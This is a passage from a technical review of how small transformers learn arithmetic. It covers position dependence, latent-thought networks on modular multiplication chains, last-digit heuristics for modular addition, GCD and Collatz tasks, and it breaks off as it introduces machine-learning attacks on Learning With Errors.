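Larger models can also depend on absolute position within their trained range. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, renumbered the positions in prompts for 33 public language models without adding any text. The tasks included copying words and adding small numbers. Raising every position number by 256 reduced accuracy by 13 to 52 percentage points in the 12 models with learned position vectors. It changed accuracy by at most 0.03 points in the 21 models with rotary embeddings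 or ALiBi. Untrained vectors did not cause the drop, since all the positions were within the models' trained range. But the models had probably seen few texts that began at position 256, so the arrangement was still unfamiliar.

### Does the network use a shortcut?

Position can provide a shortcut if it lets a network find the answer without using the relevant content. In the task studied in *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025), a trigger token appears twice in a sequence, and the network must output the token that followed it the first time. In training, ℓ irrelevant tokens come before the first trigger, and the same number come between the answer and the second trigger. If the second trigger is at place T, the answer is therefore always at place (T + 1)/2. With ℓ = 3, T is 9 and the answer is at place 5. A network can copy the token in the middle without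 looking for the earlier trigger, but this fails when the two gaps differ in length.

Kawata and colleagues prove, for a simplified one-layer transformer, that the variety of gaps in the training data determines which rule it learns. Their measure is

R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ),

where q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with gap ℓ. If every sequence has the same gap, R is 1. If the gaps from 10 to 19 are equally common, R is about 0.14. Below a certain threshold the transformer learns to find the trigger, and above a slightly higher one it relies on position and fails on some sequences with unequal gaps.

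Yudin's original network could not have used this kind of shortcut. Its training sums all started in the same place, so their position gave no information about the answer and could only help it work out which digit was which. The network also cannot have simply recalled stored answers, because it was accurate on unseen pairs.

The network may still have used a narrower shortcut, finding the two numbers by their fixed positions instead of by the plus sign. The tests do not establish this, because a network that used the plus sign to locate them could also fail if untrained position vectors distorted its input. Yudin attributes the failure to shortcuts based on surface form, but did not examine the network's activations. The evidence justifies calling the network dependent on position, but not calling its method of addition a shortcut.

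### Using distances instead of fixed places

Position schemes based on distance avoid untrained position vectors. As expected, the ALiBi network was about equally accurate at all seven places, including 0 and 8, but only at 31 to 40 percent. Yudin suggests that absolute positions help a network separate the numbers and group their digits.

Singh and colleagues found that a single ALiBi head could copy the token one place back but scored only 11 to 13 percent when copying the token two places back. ALiBi always favors the nearer token, which makes it hard to single out one further away. Other distance-based schemes have also had trouble with arithmetic. In *Shattered Compositionality*, transformers with rotary embeddings or a trainable bias for each distance learned the higher digits of four-number sums but had not learned the units digit after more than two million training steps.

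Unfamiliar distances between tokens can also lower accuracy. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, trained transformers to copy tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 places. Accuracy fell at other delays, even though the context stayed at 256 tokens and the test involved no new positions. Networks with rotary embeddings did worst, and those with no explicit position scheme did best. Yudin's filler text likewise increases the distance between the sum and the special token at the front. In a control experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the beginning of each prompt in place and moved the rest 64 positions away. Accuracy then changed by as much as 44 points, and rotary embeddings and ALiBi no longer protected models against the shift.

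Another option is to vary the position numbers themselves. In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) draw them at random from a continuous range during training, so that the numbers in longer test inputs are less likely to be new to the model. This improved performance on longer inputs. But *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) reports that training on shifted text does not guarantee success on inputs with more digits.

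### What embedding swaps and patching could establish

Yudin's position test gave the original network filler text and new position vectors at the same time. Swapping the position embeddings could separate their effects. Researchers could keep the filler but give the characters of the sum the position vectors for place 0 onward. If accuracy returned to 99 percent, the new vectors would have caused the failure. If it stayed near 1 percent, the filler alone would be enough to cause it. Researchers could also test the new vectors alone by removing the filler and giving the sum the vectors for place 16 onward.

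These swaps would locate the failure but wouldn't reveal how the network adds. To find that out, researchers would have to analyze the network at place 0, where it adds correctly, for example by looking for the sines and cosines of the rotation method.

Activation patching could test whether a repaired network represents numbers the same way at different positions. Suppose one run has 70+60 at position 16 and another has 20+60 at position 48. If the representation is shared, copying the activations for the digits of 70 over those for 20 should change the second answer from 80 to 33. But Liang and colleagues warn that replacing a whole residual vector can transfer several properties at once. The copied activations might also contain information about their old position, so a failed transfer would be hard to interpret.

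*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for wording in 13 language models. The models solved a median of 87.4 percent of ordinary sums and differences written in digits, but 36.4 percent in English words, 17.9 percent in Spanish and 6.8 percent in Italian. The researchers used attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, to find the 1 percent of MLP units that most affected the answers in each format. On average, the sets for digits and English words shared about a quarter of their units, and the overlap was smaller for Spanish and Italian.

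The models almost always got a problem in words wrong when it barely activated the units used for digits. Stronger activation made a correct answer more likely but did not guarantee one. De Varda and colleagues confirmed the link by patching the activations, but they caution that finding shared units does not establish which calculation those units perform. The same comparison in Yudin's networks could show whether a reworded sum activates the units that handle the familiar format, but not whether those units follow the reference procedure.

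## Repeated multiplication when the modulus is not prime

When a chain of calculations multiplies at every step, a composite modulus gradually erases the effect of the early inputs, while a prime modulus preserves it. Liang and Pan trained small networks on both kinds of chain. The networks, which worked through a few internal vectors before answering, were right 91 percent of the time with modulus 48 but less than 9 percent of the time with the primes 41, 43 and 47. Whether the modulus is prime explains only part of the difference, because accuracy also varied widely among the composite moduli.

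### A network that calculates in vectors

Each problem is a list of numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, all between 1 and m − 1. The running value starts at s₁ = x₁, and each later number updates it:

s_t = (s_{t−1} · x_t + 1) mod m

With modulus 50 and the inputs 12, 7 and 9, s₂ is 12 · 7 + 1 = 85, which is 35 mod 50. The answer is then 35 · 9 + 1 = 316, which is 16 mod 50. Swapping the 7 and the 9 changes the answer to 14, so a network can't ignore the order of the inputs as it can in a long sum. A chain with n steps has n + 1 inputs, and its last intermediate value is sₙ.

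The rule comes from *Iteration Head* by Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), who used modulus 11 and trained transformers to write out every intermediate value. Liang and Pan instead used a method from *CODI* by Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) that replaces the written values with vectors. After reading the problem, the network produces a vector at its last layer, passes it through a small extra network and feeds the result back in as the next input. It does this six times and then gives its answer. The six vectors are called continuous or latent thoughts.

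Nothing in the training data specifies what the vectors should contain, so the method adds a teacher. The teacher and the student are the same network, with the same weights, doing two tasks. As the teacher, it learns to write the steps and the answer. As the student, it learns to give the answer after the six vectors. A third term in the loss pulls the student's activations just before the answer toward the teacher's:

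loss = α · teacher loss + β · student loss + γ · difference between their activations

The constants α, β and γ weight the three terms, and Liang and Pan weighted them equally. Shen and colleagues left the last written step out of the teacher's examples. Otherwise, the teacher could copy the answer from that step, and its activations would carry little information about the earlier steps.

Liang and Pan's network has three layers with two attention heads each. They trained it on 2,500 examples of each length up to the longest in the experiment. They used modulus 50 except when comparing moduli.

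### Two and three steps

On two-step chains, the network computes the intermediate value s₂ and uses it. The logit lens detects s₂, and probes can read it from all six thought vectors. Probes mostly cannot read the last input, x₃, from those vectors, but they can read it at the marker that ends the thoughts and at the position where the network answers.

Activation patching also shows that the network carries s₂ through the thought vectors, sends x₃ directly to the answer position, and combines them there. Liang and Pan corrupted one input by doubling it modulo 50, then restored activations from the clean run. When they corrupted x₂, restoring either of the first two thought vectors recovered the most accuracy. When they corrupted x₃, restoring the thought vectors did almost nothing, while restoring the answer position worked well.

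Two further interventions show how s₂ reaches the answer. Liang and Pan took problems the network had solved and blocked attention from the answer position to all six thought vectors and the markers around them. Accuracy fell from 100 to 3.8 percent. They then unblocked one position at a time:

| Only position left open | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Start marker | 4.9% |
| Thought 1 | 87% |
| Thought 2 | 97% |
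| Thought 3 | 94% |
| Thought 4 | 80% |
| Thought 5 | 47% |
| Thought 6 | 28% |
| End marker | 4% |

In the other experiment, they paired problems that had the same x₃ but different values of s₂, and copied activations from one into the other. When they copied activations at the start marker, the model gave the answer to the problem the activations came from 90.1 percent of the time. The rate was 80.1 percent at the first thought vector, 71.5 percent at the second, and only 0.5 percent at the fifth.

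The start marker has a large effect in the swaps but almost none when it is the only open position. This is probably because each thought vector depends on what came before it. A swap at the start marker changes all six vectors, while a swap at the fifth leaves the first four with the original value. The start marker must already hold s₂, or the numbers needed to compute it. The thought vectors may therefore carry the value more than they calculate it, at least in chains this short.

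A three-step problem has two intermediate values. In most training runs, s₂ was readable in the early thought vectors and s₃ near the end marker, and patching confirmed that the network used them in that order. In some runs, only s₃ was readable.

These interventions matter because readable values alone are weak evidence about thought vectors. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied larger models that use such vectors, including CODI models. On school word problems, they could recover a complete expected solution for 65 to 93 percent of the correct answers if they also counted numbers from the question. For comparison, the best of five solutions taken from unrelated problems appeared only 2 to 8 percent of the time. But on logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without any thought vectors.

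Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, added a control model that used fixed, learned tokens instead of vectors fed back from its own output. Overall, expected intermediate values were readable more often at the control's thought positions than at CODI's, so their readability does not depend on feeding vectors back. Removing the thought vectors lowered CODI's accuracy on word problems from 41.8 to 25.6 percent. CODI evidently used the vectors, though it had also never been trained to answer without them.

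### Four steps and more

In chains of four or more steps, the full sequence of intermediate values is no longer readable in the thought vectors. Usually only the last value, s_n, is readable, and sometimes the last two are. In a five-step chain, for example, s₄ appeared in the early vectors and s₅ in the later ones. In a seven-step chain, s₆ and s₇ were readable. Liang and Pan saw the same pattern in chains of up to 31 steps. The last input still went directly to the answer position.

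Six thought vectors cannot hold 30 intermediate values at one per vector, but the number of vectors was not the main obstacle. Liang and Pan tried 1 to 20 vectors on 31-step chains, and using more did not reliably produce more readable steps. Networks with two to seven layers and up to eight heads gave similar results. Adding 3 or 4 at each step instead of 1 also made no difference.

Liang and Pan could still read s_n from the student's activations after they dropped the term that matches them to the teacher's, but not after they also dropped the teacher's task of writing out the steps. Learning to write the steps evidently shapes the shared weights enough for the student to represent s_n, even when it isn't trained to copy the teacher's activations.

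In patching experiments on long chains, restoring the thought vectors helped after the researchers had corrupted any input except the last, and it generally helped more for later inputs. This is expected if late inputs influence the answer more than early ones, and the algebra shows that they do for modulus 50.

### How multiplication erases the past

Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only 5 possible results because it merges values in groups of ten. For example, 3, 8, 13 and so on up to 48 all become 30. In general, multiplying by x modulo m merges values in groups of gcd(x, m), the greatest common divisor of x and m, and leaves m/gcd(x, m) possible results. If x and m have no common factor greater than 1, every value keeps a separate result. Adding 1 afterward shifts the results but doesn't change how many there are.

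With a prime modulus, no number from 1 to m − 1 shares a factor with m, so no step loses information. With modulus 50, only 20 of the 49 multipliers are lossless because they share no factor with 50. Liang and Pan use this to measure how far back inputs still affect the answer. The chance that the last k multipliers are all lossless is (20/49)^k, which is 6.8 percent for k = 3. The run of lossless multipliers at the end of the chain has an average length of less than one. This calculation is the basis for their claim that a short summary can often replace the early history.

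That measure makes the chain's memory look shorter than it is, because most losses are small. Of the 29 multipliers that lose information, 20 only merge values in pairs, which leaves 25 possibilities. Nor do repeated losses always add up. Several steps together have the same form as a single one:

s_T = (s_j · X + C) mod m

Here X is the product of all the multipliers after step j, and C depends only on those multipliers. These steps map gcd(X, m) different values of s_j to each possible result. Multiplying by 2 and then by 4 gives X = 8, and gcd(8, 50) is 2, so the second multiplication loses no more information about s_j. The result stops depending on s_j only when X is a multiple of m. For modulus 50, that requires an even multiplier and either two multipliers divisible by 5 or a single multiplier of 25.

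If the multipliers are random, the last two determine the result on their own in only 4 percent of long chains. The last ten do so in about 60 percent, and the last twenty in about 91 percent. On average, it takes the last 10.4 multipliers. Recent inputs matter more than earlier ones, but a network that used only the last two or three would lack necessary information on most chains.

### Accuracy from modulus 41 to modulus 50

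Liang and Pan compared three kinds of three-layer network on chains of up to 32 inputs. One wrote out its steps, one used thought vectors, and the third was an ordinary transformer that answered at once. The "memory" column gives the average number of final multipliers needed to erase everything earlier. Liang and Pan do not calculate this number, but it follows from the factors of the modulus:

| Modulus | Memory | Written steps | Thought vectors | Ordinary transformer |
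|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 = 2⁴ · 3 | 6.0 | 100% | 91.1% | 45.6% |
| 45 = 3² · 5 | 7.8 | 100% | 67.1% | 39.9% |
| 42 = 2 · 3 · 7 | 9.1 | 100% | 66.4% | 35.7% |
| 50 = 2 · 5² | 10.4 | 100% | 44.0% | 25.8% |
| 44 = 2² · 11 | 14.8 | 97.3% | 34.2% | 18.4% |
| 49 = 7² | 16.0 | 100% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| 46 = 2 · 23 | 45.1 | 93.6% | 16.7% | 5.9% |
| 41 (prime) | unlimited | 100% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 43 (prime) | unlimited | 28.7% | 8.6% | 5.3% |
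| 47 (prime) | unlimited | 90.9% | 8.3% | 2.1% |

For both kinds of network that don't write their steps, accuracy falls whenever the memory gets longer. The share of lossless multipliers predicts accuracy less well. It is 55 percent for modulus 45 and 49 percent for modulus 46, yet the thought-vector network was far more accurate with 45. Multiplying modulo 46 often loses information, but nearly always only whether the value is odd or even. Among the multipliers from 1 to 45, only 23 erases everything except whether the value is odd or even.

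The table therefore supports Liang and Pan's explanation that accuracy depends on information loss, but composite moduli vary too much to treat as one category. With modulus 46, the network did only about twice as well as with the primes. The sample is also small, with ten moduli and apparently one reported score for each.

With the prime moduli, the thought-vector network probably solved only the shortest chains. A chain of one input requires only copying, and a chain of two requires one multiplication and one addition. If the network answered all chains of these two lengths correctly and guessed on the other 30 lengths, and every length counted equally, it would score 8.5 percent with modulus 41. The measured score was 8.7 percent, and the scores for 43 and 47 fit the same calculation equally well.

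The logit lens results are consistent with this. With modulus 41, s_n was no longer readable in the thought vectors on long chains, and even two-step chains showed no reliable intermediate value. Liang and Pan report that the patterns with the composite moduli were largely the same as with 50.

### Networks that write their steps

Writing out the steps removes most of the difficulty here too. Cabannes and colleagues worked out how a two-layer transformer produces them. In the first layer, attention finds the marker at the end of the input. The network uses the marker's position and the current position to calculate which input comes next, and attention in the second layer retrieves that input. The later parts of the network combine it with the value just written. They need to learn only how each pair of value and input determines the next value, which is in principle no harder for a prime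 modulus.

When Cabannes and colleagues blocked either of these attention patterns, accuracy fell almost to chance. Accuracy remained perfect when they removed all attention except these two patterns.

In Liang and Pan's comparison, the networks that wrote out their steps solved every chain with modulus 41 and 90.9 percent with modulus 47, but only 28.7 percent with modulus 43. Lossless steps cannot explain the low score, since the steps for 41 and 47 are also lossless. A bad training run is more likely, though Liang and Pan offer no explanation.

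The ordinary transformers were less accurate than the thought-vector networks with every modulus, but more intermediate steps were readable in one of them than in the thought-vector networks. In this three-layer transformer, trained on five-step chains, each intermediate value was readable at the position of the next input, similar to how results pass from step to step in ordered chains of sums. A five-layer transformer showed almost no trace of this. The number of readable steps is therefore a poor guide to which type of network will be more accurate.

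### The same split without arithmetic

Prime and composite moduli differ in more than information loss, so Liang and Pan built a task with no arithmetic in it. The task has 50 states and a fixed set of eight functions, each a table that sends every state to some state. Each problem gives a starting state and a list of functions. The network has to learn the eight tables during training and apply the listed functions in order.

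Some of the functions only rearrange the 50 states, so they lose no information. The others merge states, leaving between 1 and 49 possible results. Liang and Pan varied the share of rearrangements, α, from 0 to 1. At α = 1, no step loses information, as with a prime modulus. At lower values, some steps lose information that no later function can restore, because a function cannot send one state to two different results.

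For chains of two to four steps, the intermediate states were readable at every α, and patching on two- and three-step chains confirmed that the network used them. For seven and nine steps, readability depended on α. If some functions merged states, the last intermediate state was readable and the earlier ones mostly were not. If all eight functions only rearranged the states, even the last one was not readable. Composite and prime moduli differ in the same way, so the difference does not depend on anything specific to multiplication.

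Five-step chains complicate the explanation. At α = 0, where every function merges states, the network showed its intermediate states step by step. At 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 it showed only the late ones, and at 1 it showed none. More information loss made it easier to keep all the steps. If loss simply encouraged networks to skip the early steps, the late-only pattern should have been strongest at α = 0. Liang and Pan conclude that the task's difficulty relative to the network's capacity determines the pattern. A network tracks every step while it can, tracks only the late states when it can't and the task allows this, and otherwise fails.

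### Is keeping only late states a defect?

Keeping only the latest value is compatible with the reference procedure, which needs only s_n and x_{n+1} to get the answer. Someone working through the chain on paper could likewise erase each value after using it. The late-only pattern fits two explanations of how the network obtains s_n. The network might compute every earlier value at positions or in a form that the logit lens misses, or it might work out s_n from a limited number of recent inputs.

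A network can compute the exact result from recent inputs alone if it goes back far enough. Liu and colleagues use this in their proofs for systems in which every input either rearranges the states or resets the system to one particular state. The latest reset and the rearrangements after it determine the current state. The original task of Cabannes and colleagues works this way with modulus 11, even though 11 is prime, because they allowed 0 as an input, and multiplying by 0 and adding 1 always gives 1. Liang and Pan's prime moduli are lossless only because they excluded 0 as an input.

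With modulus 50, no single allowed input causes such a reset, and the number of recent multipliers that determine the result varies from chain to chain. The last ten multipliers are enough to determine the answer on about 60 percent of long chains. A rule that always used only those ten would have to guess part of the answer on the rest, so this shortcut would fail on some inputs even within the training distribution. The network's 44 percent accuracy is consistent with such a rule, but also with a step-by-step method that makes frequent errors.

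Testing the network on chains made only of lossless multipliers would distinguish between these explanations. For modulus 50, these are the 20 numbers that share no prime factor with 50, such as 3, 7, 9 and 11. Every early input then affects the answer, so a network that used only recent inputs would fall to about chance accuracy, while one that tracked the running value accurately would do as well as before. Ordinary held-out data can't provide this test for long chains, because with random inputs, all 31 multipliers in a 32-input chain would be lossless only about once in a trillion chains. Liang and Pan report no such test on a network trained with random multipliers.

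In the experiments with prime moduli and rearrangements, the networks failed because they did not learn a method that worked for more than a few steps. Unfamiliar test inputs were not the cause here, since the networks had also trained on lossless steps.

Liang and Pan attribute this to a limited number of layers and thought vectors, which would have to carry the running value through every step. But prime moduli have an exact shortcut of their own. Because every multiplier can be undone by division, the whole chain can be written as

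s_T = P_T · (x₁ + 1/P₂ + 1/P₃ + … + 1/P_T) mod m,

where P_t is the product x₂ · x₃ · … · x_t and 1/P_t is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by P_t. Modulo 7, the inputs 3, 5 and 2 give P₂ = 5 and P₃ = 3, whose inverses are 3 and 5. The bracket is 3 + 3 + 5 = 11, or 4, and 3 · 4 = 12 gives 5. Working step by step also gives 5.

A transformer could find all the products at once by adding discrete logarithms, then add all the inverses at once. This takes two rounds of counting for a chain of any length, although longer chains need wider MLPs. Liu and colleagues' theorem on solvable automata also covers this case. A prime modulus therefore rules out dropping the early inputs, but the network could still calculate in parallel. The poor results with primes reflect what training found rather than a limit on what such networks can represent.

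Better supervision can help networks learn lossless steps. Li and colleagues trained language models on a million sequences of 100 rearrangements, and in most of them gave the correct arrangement after every step. The models learned to combine the rearrangements in parallel. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trains a model's recurrent internal states directly, whereas CODI sets no targets for its six vectors. The model with supervised states handled sequences longer than those in its training data, and did so better than a model that wrote out its steps, both on parity, where every update is lossless, and on a task with several changing variables.

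## Answers read from the last digits

The factors of a modulus affect how much information about earlier numbers remains in a chain of multiplications. They also affect how many digits a network needs when it reads numbers as written digits. Some residues depend only on the last digit or two, and transformers learn these much more easily than residues that depend on the whole number.

### Why 100 is easier than 101

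The sum 4372 + 1589 is 5961, which is 61 modulo 100. The last two digits of each number are enough to find this, since 72 + 89 = 161. Putting a 1 in front of 4372 adds 10,000, a multiple of 100, so the answer is still 61. Modulo 101, the original answer is 2, because 59 · 101 = 5959, but the extra 1 changes it to 3, because 10,000 is one more than 99 · 101.

The last k digits of a number determine its residue modulo m if m divides the kth power of the base. In base 10, one digit is enough for moduli 2, 5 and 10, two digits for moduli such as 4, 25, 50 and 100, and three for moduli such as 8 and 200. For a modulus such as 3, 7 or 101, every digit matters. This difficulty comes from the notation, since in base 101 the last digit of a number is its residue modulo 101.

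*Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reported that transformers trained to add five-digit numbers modulo 100 or 1000 could also add much longer ones. With moduli 101 and 128, however, none of the models learned to add even the five-digit numbers they were trained on.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, trained networks that did learn the shorter sums. They used a six-layer transformer with learned position vectors and a training set of about 100,000 sums for each modulus. In most of these sets, the longer number in each sum had exactly four digits. The researchers then tested the networks on pairs of longer numbers:

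| Modulus | 4 digits | 5 digits | 6 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 99.3% | 92.0% | 93.1% | 91.4% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 101 | 100% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 150 | 100% | 33.2% | 33.6% | 32.3% | 33.7% |
| 201 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Xu and colleagues explain all these results with one rule. The network keeps the last four digits of each number, adds them and reduces the total:

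answer = ((a mod 10⁴) + (b mod 10⁴)) mod p

For 14372 + 1589 modulo 101, this rule gives 2 instead of the correct answer, 3. With modulus 101, the rule predicted all of the network's answers at every length from five to nine digits, although nearly all of those answers were wrong. It predicted at least 99.7 percent of the answers with modulus 150, and between 90 and 97 percent with modulus 201.

The rule also explains the small differences in accuracy. Let A and B be the parts of the two numbers in front of the last four digits. Ignoring them does no harm if 10⁴ · (A + B) is a multiple of p, which is the case when A + B is a multiple of

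p′ = p / gcd(p, 10⁴).

For modulus 150, p′ is 3, so the rule is right about a third of the time. For modulus 101, p′ is 101. The rule is never right for two five-digit numbers, because A + B is between 2 and 18. With six-digit numbers, A + B can equal 101, and the rule is right about 1 percent of the time. For modulus 201, the rule is never right even with six-digit numbers, because A + B is at most 198. As expected, the measured accuracy for 201 stayed at zero until the numbers had seven digits.

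These matches show that the rule describes the network's outputs, but not that the network adds badly, because the rule and true modular addition give the same answers for numbers below 10,000. Like Yudin's original network, this one failed at digit places that held only padding zeros in its training sums. Xu and colleagues also state the result as a theorem, but the tests are better evidence because the proof largely assumes that the network's output doesn't depend on those places.

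With modulus 100, reading the last four digits gives the same answers as reading the last two, so correct answers don't show that the network reads only two. Both rules are exact for numbers of any length.

### A rule for greatest common divisors

The best-described digit heuristic comes from a related task, finding the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers. The GCD is the largest number that divides both, so the GCD of 45 and 60 is 15. In an earlier study, *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2024) trained four-layer transformers to find it for pairs of numbers up to a million, written as digits in a chosen base.

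In base 10, the best network answered 84.7 percent of random pairs correctly. That is less impressive than it sounds, because about 61 percent of random pairs have a GCD of 1. Charton also tested the network on roughly 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100, and it got only 13 of the 100 GCDs right. The other 87 got wrong answers, but almost always the same wrong answer for the same GCD. A single rule covers both kinds:

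answer = the largest number in D that divides both a and b

D is the set of divisors that the network has learned. In base 10, its members up to 100 are 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. Each is a product of 2s and 5s, the prime factors of 10. The only common divisors of 45 and 60 in D are 1 and 5, so the rule gives 5. The network did answer 5 on test pairs with a GCD of 15. It answered 10 when the GCD was 30, and 1 when the GCD was 7.

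Changing the base changes which greatest common divisors (GCDs) a network gets right, even though the numbers stay the same. In base 2, a network can count the zeros at the end of each number and raise 2 to the smaller count. For 8 and 12, written 1000 and 1100, the smaller count is two, so the network correctly answers 2² = 4. For 7 and 14, written 111 and 1110, the smaller count is zero, so it answers 1 instead of 7. In base 31, networks got only the GCDs 1 and 31 right. This is strong evidence that the networks rely on the written digits, although Charton studied only inputs and outputs, not activations.

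The rule even predicts overall accuracy. Among random pairs, a share of 6/(π²k²) have GCD k. If a network is right whenever the GCD is a product of primes that divide the base, adding up these shares gives

accuracy = (6/π²) · Π p²/(p² − 1),

with one factor for each such prime p. The result is close to Charton's measurements:

| Base | Primes | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Correct GCDs up to 100 |
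|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 81.1% | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 84.4% | 84.7% | 13 |
| 11 | 11 | 61.3% | 61.8% | 2 |
| 15 | 3, 5 | 71.2% | 71.7% | 9 |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 95.0% | 94.7% | 27 |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 97.0% | 96.8% | 38 |

(Charton's own formula is the same for a single prime but differs for several. It gives 80.3 percent for base 15, far above the measured value.)

A network can therefore be right on 95 percent of random pairs and still fail on most possible GCDs. Held-out accuracy barely reflects these failures because those GCDs are rare.

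### How the training examples change the rule

The networks learned D in steps. In base 30, the network began with 17 correct GCDs. When it learned 25, it also got 50, 75 and 100 right, because it could already handle factors of 2, 3 and 4. With large bases, some networks eventually learned small primes that do not divide the base. In base 1000, progress seemed to have stopped for 100 epochs before accuracy on GCD 3 rose from 0.2 to 93 percent within five epochs. Charton compares this to grokking, although the network trained on new examples throughout and had no fixed set to memorize.

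The choice of training examples made a larger difference. If every number up to a million is equally likely, about 90 percent of them exceed 100,000, and the network almost never trains on an easy pair such as 6 and 9. Charton therefore drew the numbers from a log-uniform distribution, in which one-digit numbers are as common as six-digit ones. In a further experiment he also made large GCDs more common. The test pairs did not change. These are the numbers of correct GCDs up to 100:

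| Training examples | Base 10 | Base 420 | Base 1000 | Best base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All numbers equally likely | 13 | 38 | 14 | 38 |
| More small numbers | 48 | 59 | 71 | 73 |
| More small numbers and more large GCDs | 65 | 88 | 91 | 91 |

The rule still described the answers, but with a larger D. For instance, some of the best networks that had trained on more small numbers answered 1 for every prime GCD from 29 to 97, because they had not learned those primes.

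The rule no longer held when all GCDs from 1 to 100 were made equally common in the training data. The base-10 network still grouped the pairs as before, with GCDs such as 1, 3, 7 and 9 in one group, but its answer for that whole group changed from 1 at epoch 266 to mostly 11 or 19 at epoch 267 and 73 at epoch 268. Over those three epochs, accuracy on random pairs fell from 81 percent to 6 percent and then 4 percent.

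This failure helps explain the original rule. The network can't distinguish a GCD of 5 from one of 15 or 35, so its best guess is the most common GCD in the group. With ordinary random pairs, that is 5, which is right for about 84 percent of the group. When all GCDs are equally common, every member of the group is an equally good guess. "The largest number in D" therefore depends on both which divisors the network can detect and how often each answer appears in training.

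When a network using base 1000 was trained on pairs in which every GCD was equally common, it eventually got 95 of the 100 GCDs right, more than any network whose training preserved the rule. But it was right on only 43 percent of pairs with a GCD of 1, by far the most common GCD in random pairs.

### Predictable errors in Collatz sequences

The main follow-up, *Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, November 2025), used the Collatz sequence, which replaces an odd number n with (3n + 1)/2 and an even one with n/2. The networks received an odd number up to a trillion and had to apply consecutive odd steps until the result was even, then halve it until it was odd again. For example, 13 becomes 20 after one odd step, then 10 and 5 after two halvings, so the answer is 5.

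After about 300 million examples, accuracy was 99.7 percent in bases 24 and 32 but 25 percent in base 3. The networks learned groups of inputs that shared a residue modulo a power of 2. Each group corresponded to particular numbers of odd steps and halvings. The base-11 network was correct on at least 96 percent of inputs with residues 1, 9 or 11 modulo 16 and on less than 1 percent of the others. These are three of the eight odd residues, so its overall accuracy was 37 percent.

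Most of the wrong answers also followed a rule. In odd bases, typically about 70 percent of errors were the right answer multiplied by 2, 4 or another small power of 2, because the network had halved too few times. The base-11 network had learned only cases with a single halving, so its rule gives 10 for the input 13. Researchers can find these errors from the outputs alone by checking for such multiples, but an accuracy score does not distinguish them from random wrong answers.

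The base matters partly because of parity. Every correct answer is odd. In an even base, the last digit alone shows whether a number is odd, and the networks rarely gave an even answer. Many of their errors in even bases such as 26 differed by a small odd number from a power of 2 times the right answer, which made the last digit odd. In an odd base, parity depends on the sum of all the digits, and transformers have difficulty reducing such long sums. A quarter of the base-27 network's answers were even.

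These networks do more than read last digits. The same groups appeared in the same order in every base, whereas the divisors in the GCD study depended on the base. Charton and Narayanan conclude that the networks learned real properties of the Collatz sequence instead of shortcuts. However, they demonstrate only that the outputs follow a partial rule, with the right arithmetic but the wrong number of repetitions on the harder inputs.

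### Related moduli that improve together

The evidence for a partial rule is weaker in modular exponentiation, which means finding aᵇ mod c. Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, applied Charton's methods to this task, with a and b up to a million and c from 1 to 100. Training on more small numbers helped again. Test accuracy was 13 percent when all values of a and b were equally likely and 80 percent when they were sampled log-uniformly. Writing the numbers in base 999 or 1000 also worked better than using the prime bases 1013 and 1279.

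Between epochs 1725 and 1750, accuracy rose from about 20 to 100 percent for the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92, which are all the multiples of 23 up to 100. Multiples of 31, 39 and 47 showed a similar effect. The network may have learned to find residues modulo 23 and combined them with residues it could already find for smaller moduli. For example, the residues modulo 4 and 23 together determine the residue modulo 92.

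The timing suggests such a shared rule but does not prove it. Africa and colleagues plotted the main directions of variation in the number embeddings before and after the jump. They colored the numbers by parity, smallest prime factor, residue modulo 5 and several other properties, and found no clear structure. Multiples of 23 did not cluster together either. This is not strong evidence against a shared rule, because Nguyen's multiplication networks also appeared unstructured until he sorted the residues by discrete logarithm.

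Last digits do not explain which moduli were learned first. In base 1000, the last token alone determines the residue of *a* modulo 5, 8, 20 and 25, but the paper lists none of these among the moduli learned in the first 100 epochs. The list does include 12, 14, 15 and 18, for which the last token is not enough.

At one checkpoint, the network also answered 19 for all 10,012 samples whose correct answer was 91, an error that at first resembled Charton's rule. But those samples contained only 512 different problems. When Africa and colleagues removed duplicates and sampled more widely, the most common wrong answer was 1. They suggest that the network falls back on 1 for rare problems. This could explain some errors, but they have no rule that predicts them all.

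According to the summary of a later version by Africa and colleagues, activation patching showed that the attention heads in the last layer are enough to reproduce the full network's behavior when aᵇ is smaller than c. In such cases, as with 2³ mod 50, there is nothing to reduce, so the experiment does not show how the network finds a residue.

### Nearly always wrong, but still informative

In the Learning With Errors problem, networks can reveal a rule while almost never giving an exact answer. This problem underlies many encryption systems designed to resist quantum computers. Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*, describe it as recovering a secret list of numbers s₁ to sₙ from many examples of the form

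b = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ + e (mod q),

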